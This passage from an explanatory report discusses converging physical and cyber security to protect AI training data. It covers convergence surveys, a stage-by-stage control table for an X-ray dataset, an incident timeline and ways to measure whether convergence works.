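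The committee also gives an example of stricter door checks at higher building levels. Levels 1 to 3 require a card, level 4 can add a PIN, and level 5 can add a biometric check such as a fingerprint. At Google, a colleague of Linwei Ding scanned him in. Only the biometric check would have stopped her, since he could have told her his PIN.

### Why earlier efforts disappointed

Security companies have promoted convergence for about 20 years. The Security Industry Association represents more than 1,400 of them, yet its *Security Convergence 2024* (2024) partly blames them for the slow progress. The report says manufacturers focused on connecting their products, which didn't benefit the wider business enough to attract funding. Convergence also had no agreed definition, and organisations that went ahead anyway ran into office politics.

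The association illustrates the problem with a meeting about "key management", in which the two teams might take 20 minutes to realise that one means metal keys and the other means encryption keys. An AI developer needs both teams to understand both kinds, because someone with the metal key to a server cage may be able to reach the machine that holds the encryption key.

The association now describes convergence as a continuing practice built on technology, business knowledge, risk and governance. It counts most work that involves at least two of these as convergence, and concedes that most modern projects involve at least two. That definition is too broad to help a company decide what to change. Whitman, Mattord and Kotwica (2026), in *Best Practices in Security Convergence*, report that organisations still struggle to define convergence and put it into practice.

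### From monthly meetings to a single chief

The examples of convergence below come from the Interagency Security Committee and from interviews by Beck, Gips and McFarland Pierce in *The State of Security Convergence in the United States, Europe, and India*, a 2019 study for ASIS International's research foundation.

| Form | Example | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings | The heads of cyber and physical security at a US financial company meet monthly to discuss building access and data centres | Nobody has to act between meetings |
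| Written agreement | In 2020 US Citizenship and Immigration Services put its IT and security offices under one charter to install door systems | It covers only the work it names |
| Council | Heads of security, IT and cybersecurity sit with legal and insider-threat staff | It is too slow for an incident at night |
| Single office or chief | In 2008 NASA appointed a manager for integrated security strategy | One person has to understand several fields |

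The two teams at an American e-commerce company audit its data centres together but remain separate. Its security director prefers this to a merger, but told Beck and colleagues that cooperation suffers when people don't get along. A written agreement would make cooperation less dependent on personalities. Keeping the teams separate with such an agreement is probably the best choice for most AI developers, since only a few tasks, such as repairs, deliveries, disposal and incidents, need both teams.

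### What the surveys found

Beck and colleagues invited about 8,000 senior security professionals to take a survey; 1,018 answered at least some questions and 555 finished. In 24% of organisations, one department handled both physical and cyber security. The share rises to 52% with the inclusion of organisations that had merged either function with business continuity, the planning that keeps an organisation running through a disruption. About half of respondents said that their physical and cyber teams interacted only when circumstances required it.

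The researchers had expected to find even less convergence, as co-author Michael Gips explains in ASIS International's *How Converged Are Corporate Security Functions?* The ASIS Foundation repeated the survey in 2021 and published the results as *Security Convergence and Business Continuity* (2022). ASIS International's *Convergence* gives further figures from that survey and one from 2007. The Security Executive Council's *Security Optimization* (2022), a study with Kennesaw State University, examined how closely the teams cooperated as well as whether they had merged.

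| Survey | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte white paper, 2007 | Not given | 24% had some form of convergence |
| Perpetuity Research, 2016 | 289 | 31% had one senior person responsible for physical and cyber security |
| Beck and colleagues, 2019 | 1,018 | 24% had merged physical and cyber security; 52% had merged at least two of three functions |
| ASIS Foundation, 2021 | 1,092 | 60% had converged partly or fully, 29% of them fully |
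| Security Executive Council, 2021–22 | 88 | 19% had merged the teams, 45% had formal partnerships, 34% cooperated only when necessary |

In 2021, 29% of all respondents reported full convergence and another 31% partial convergence. The total of 60% should be compared with the 52% from 2019, not with the 24%, because it also counts mergers with business continuity. The rise of eight percentage points is plausible. In 2019, 48% of organisations had merged nothing, and 15% of those planned to do so within two years:

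0.48 × 0.15 ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

However, the two surveys sampled different groups. The 2019 survey covered the United States, Europe and India and included people outside ASIS, while the 2021 survey went to ASIS members in about 90 countries. Most partial mergers in 2021 joined physical security to business continuity and left out cybersecurity, which would do little to protect training data.

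The benefits that converged organisations in the 2019 survey named most often were better alignment with company goals (40%), better communication (39%) and shared practices (35%). Of these organisations, 44% reported no drawbacks and 29% reported confusion over roles. Among organisations that hadn't converged, about 41% blamed rivalry between departments and about 41% blamed differences in culture and skills. In the same group, 78% thought convergence would strengthen their security, but 69% had no plans to try it.

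In the 2021 survey, 86% of respondents thought convergence strengthened security overall, but only 73% thought it strengthened cybersecurity, and nearly 24% expected no change. The cybersecurity figure is more relevant to training data, since most attacks on it don't involve entering a building.

All these figures come from respondents judging their own organisations. Many were physical security managers, who might gain influence from a merger. AlertEnterprise, which sells software for converged security, sponsored the 2019 study and supported the Security Industry Association's review. The 2021 study explicitly aimed to help the industry move towards convergence. The Security Executive Council, which advises security managers, sent its invitation to about 60,000 people and got 88 usable responses.

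The Security Executive Council's *Convergence Report* (2023) found strong cooperation in both merged and separate departments, and attributed it to good relationships and openness. The council's main conclusion is more credible because it doesn't favour mergers.

### One dataset from arrival to disposal

In this example, the medical software company discussed earlier receives its file of 20,000 X-ray reports by courier on an encrypted drive and keeps it on its own servers in a locked room. One employee, the data owner, is responsible for the file from start to finish. The table gives one physical, one cyber and one personnel control for each stage.

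| Stage | Control | Who owns it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Physical: check the seal and lock the drive away | Guards | Delivery log with seal number |
| Arrival | Cyber: verify the supplier's signature on an isolated machine | Data engineers | First entry in the data log |
| Arrival | Personnel: require the supplier to vet its labellers | Purchasing | Supplier's signed statement |
| Labelling | Physical: keep phones and cameras out of the labelling room | Guards | Door and locker log |
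| Labelling | Cyber: let each account change only its assigned reports | Data engineers | List of changes by account |
| Labelling | Personnel: finish background checks before opening accounts | Human resources | Date of clearance |
| Storage | Physical: admit technicians only with a work order | Guards | Badge scan and work order |
| Storage | Cyber: check the file's hash every night | Cybersecurity | Result of each check |
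| Storage | Personnel: review every three months who still needs access | Data owner | Signed access list |
| Training | Physical: inspect any server opened since the last run | Facilities staff | Inspection report |
| Training | Cyber: reject files that fail the hash or signature check | Training engineers | Hash of the data used |
| Training | Personnel: report leavers and job changes the same day | Human resources | Notice and time of account closure |
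| Backup | Physical: keep the backup drive in a safe at another site | Guards | Form signed at each handover |
| Backup | Cyber: restore a copy each month and check its hash | Cybersecurity | Test result |
| Backup | Personnel: bar people who edit the live data from managing backups | IT manager | List of roles |
| Disposal | Physical: shred the drive in front of a witness | Facilities staff | Certificate with serial number |
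| Disposal | Cyber: destroy every copy of the encryption key | Cybersecurity | Key log |
| Disposal | Personnel: vet the disposal company's staff | Purchasing | Vetting record |

When a dataset arrives, the engineer opens it on an isolated machine, since a malicious dataset can attack the computer that opens it, as happened at Hugging Face. The supplier's statement about its labellers is probably the weakest of the 18 records because the company can't easily check it. Radiologists still have to read a sample of the reports to look for false ones.

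The records are much more useful if staff can match them. The door system may identify a technician by a badge number, the server by a username and the repair company by a job number, so someone has to maintain a list that links these identifiers. The systems' clocks also have to agree. If the door system's clock is ten minutes fast, a technician who caused a fault can appear to have arrived after it.

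### A failed hash check at three in the morning

Suppose a technician enters the server room one night without a work order, and the nightly check on the X-ray reports then fails.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The technician enters with a valid badge |
| 02:31 | The storage server goes offline for nine minutes |
| 03:00 | The hash check fails |
| 03:02 | A combined alert goes to the engineer on call and the guards' desk |
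| 03:10 | The engineer cancels the 06:00 training run, blocks changes to the file and copies the logs to another machine |
| 03:10 | A guard finds the technician, keeps people away from the server and saves the camera footage |
| 03:30 | The facilities manager asks the repair company who ordered the visit |
| 04:15 | The engineer compares the file with the last good backup |

The two warnings would rarely coincide by chance. If the hash check fails for innocent reasons on six nights a year, and technicians make unscheduled visits on 12 unrelated nights, the expected number of coincidences is:

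365 × (6/365) × (12/365) ≈ 0.2 a year

That is about one every five years. But the warnings may share an innocent cause, such as a failing drive that corrupts the file and also leads the repair company to send someone. In that case, comparing the file with the backup would probably show stretches of unreadable data, and the engineer could restore the file and do nothing more that night.

If the comparison instead shows 60 labels changed from "urgent" to "routine", someone must have used an account or an encryption key. A faulty drive doesn't explain such precise changes, and the technician couldn't have made them just by handling an encrypted drive. The engineer checks which account last wrote to the file, and human resources can confirm whether the account's owner was on leave or about to quit.

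The camera footage may show whether the technician attached anything to the server. FedTech (2025), a magazine about government technology, notes that cameras in server rooms can record someone installing a device that network scans don't immediately detect. If the footage shows a device, the company has to remove it, inspect the server and replace every key stored on it, as well as restore the file.

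Without the combined alert, the engineer might have restored the backup in the morning and put a server with a hidden device back into use. The company also has to authorise the engineer in advance to cancel a training run without waking an executive. A false alarm would delay the run by a few hours, but training on the altered file could mean repeating the whole run.

### Cost and culture

Convergence rarely saves much money. Kennedy (2024) includes financial savings in the definition of convergence, but only 7% of converged organisations in the 2019 survey named lower costs as a main benefit, and 6% said their costs rose. Managers interviewed by the Security Executive Council also struggled to measure any savings.

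Merging physical and cyber security departments can weaken cybersecurity. The security chief of a European energy company told Beck and colleagues that everyone in the merged department earned about the same, so the company could afford only a junior cybersecurity specialist. An American retailer kept its cybersecurity team separate after a major data breach because it wanted the team to concentrate on protecting customers' data.

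These are good arguments against merging departments, but not against a written agreement. In the X-ray example, every control has an owner in an existing department. The company would still have to pay for the combined alert, the list that connects the records and a few joint exercises. It could start with disposal or server repairs and add more once the teams trust each other.

Cultural differences are harder to remove, and managers rarely see them as their own fault. In ASIS International's *Research* (2025), 75% of chief security officers named organisational silos and fragmented data as a primary barrier. A written agreement can require staff to report an unscheduled visit, even if it doesn't improve relations between them.

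### Guards don't need to understand training data

Physical security staff often know little about computers. One manager told the Security Executive Council that the physical security team jokes about needing a "decoder ring" to understand cybersecurity colleagues. Neither such a team nor most cybersecurity specialists could spot a poisoned X-ray report.

In the X-ray example, guards need to know which rooms and drives hold the data, which visits need a work order, and why they shouldn't let anyone restart a suspect server. They don't have to judge the data itself, and a short drill could teach them the rest. ASIS International describes a South African security company whose guards work with the IT team to learn what it does, while IT staff tour the sites to see how people use the equipment. Without such a tour, an engineer may not realise that the server room door doesn't close properly.

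The reverse problem is just as serious. A cybersecurity chief who takes charge of the guards may know little about locks, searches or interviewing suspects. That is another reason for most AI developers to keep two specialists and give them joint duties.

### Cameras and door systems as new ways in

Modern cameras and door readers are networked computers, so connecting them to other systems gives intruders more ways in. The Interagency Security Committee cites a breach at a Silicon Valley camera provider that gave hackers live views from more than 150,000 cameras in hospitals, prisons, police departments and factories. A camera in a server room could show an intruder when the room is empty or what an administrator types.

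An intruder who controls the door system could also erase an entry or add a false one. In the X-ray example, that might hide the technician's visit or make an innocent employee look guilty. The company therefore shouldn't treat a badge record as proof, and it should keep a copy of the records on a separate machine.

Cameras and door readers are safest on their own network, where they can send records to the alert system but not accept commands from it. They also need software updates, which a physical security team may overlook. US Citizenship and Immigration Services made its IT office responsible for the updates, while its security office continued to control who could enter. To do this, it connected the door systems to the agency's main network, which makes them easier to update but harder to isolate.

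### Companies that rent their machines

Many AI developers rent computing power and never enter the building where their data is stored. If the X-ray company moved to a cloud provider, it would still control deliveries and its labelling room. The provider would take over the physical controls for storage, training, backup and disposal.

The company can ask the provider for audits, records of opened servers, and proof that old drives were destroyed. A small customer probably won't get a live feed of badge records, because it would also reveal information about the provider's staff and other customers. Without the feed, the joint response would be slower, and the company might have to treat an unexplained hash failure as an attack until the provider replied.

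Convergence is therefore less useful to such a company, but it still has some value. Someone could steal an engineer's laptop from the office, or a former employee could keep a working badge and password. Human resources and both security teams can deal with those risks without controlling a data centre. If the developer's staff also work from home, a written procedure for lost laptops and departing employees may be all the convergence it needs.

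### No measurement of the effect on poisoning

None of these surveys measures whether convergence reduces data poisoning. They also don't compare the number of break-ins or data thefts at organisations with and without converged security, so they can't show that convergence prevents attacks of any kind. The case for using it to protect AI data is based on reasoning from individual incidents.

The effect of convergence would be hard to measure by counting real attacks. Suppose 1% of companies with separate teams detect a poisoning attack each year, and convergence halves the rate to 0.5%. By the usual statistical standards, a one-year study would need about 4,700 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result could still mislead, because converged companies might detect more of the attacks they suffer and so appear to be attacked more often.

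Exercises would be more practical. With a company's permission, researchers could stage an unscheduled visit to its server room and alter a harmless copy of a dataset the same night, then record whether anyone connected the two events. If separate teams made the connection in 40% of tests and converged teams in 70%, about 42 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference. To reduce bias from better-run companies choosing to converge, the researchers could recruit companies that already want a joint programme and randomly choose which ones start first.
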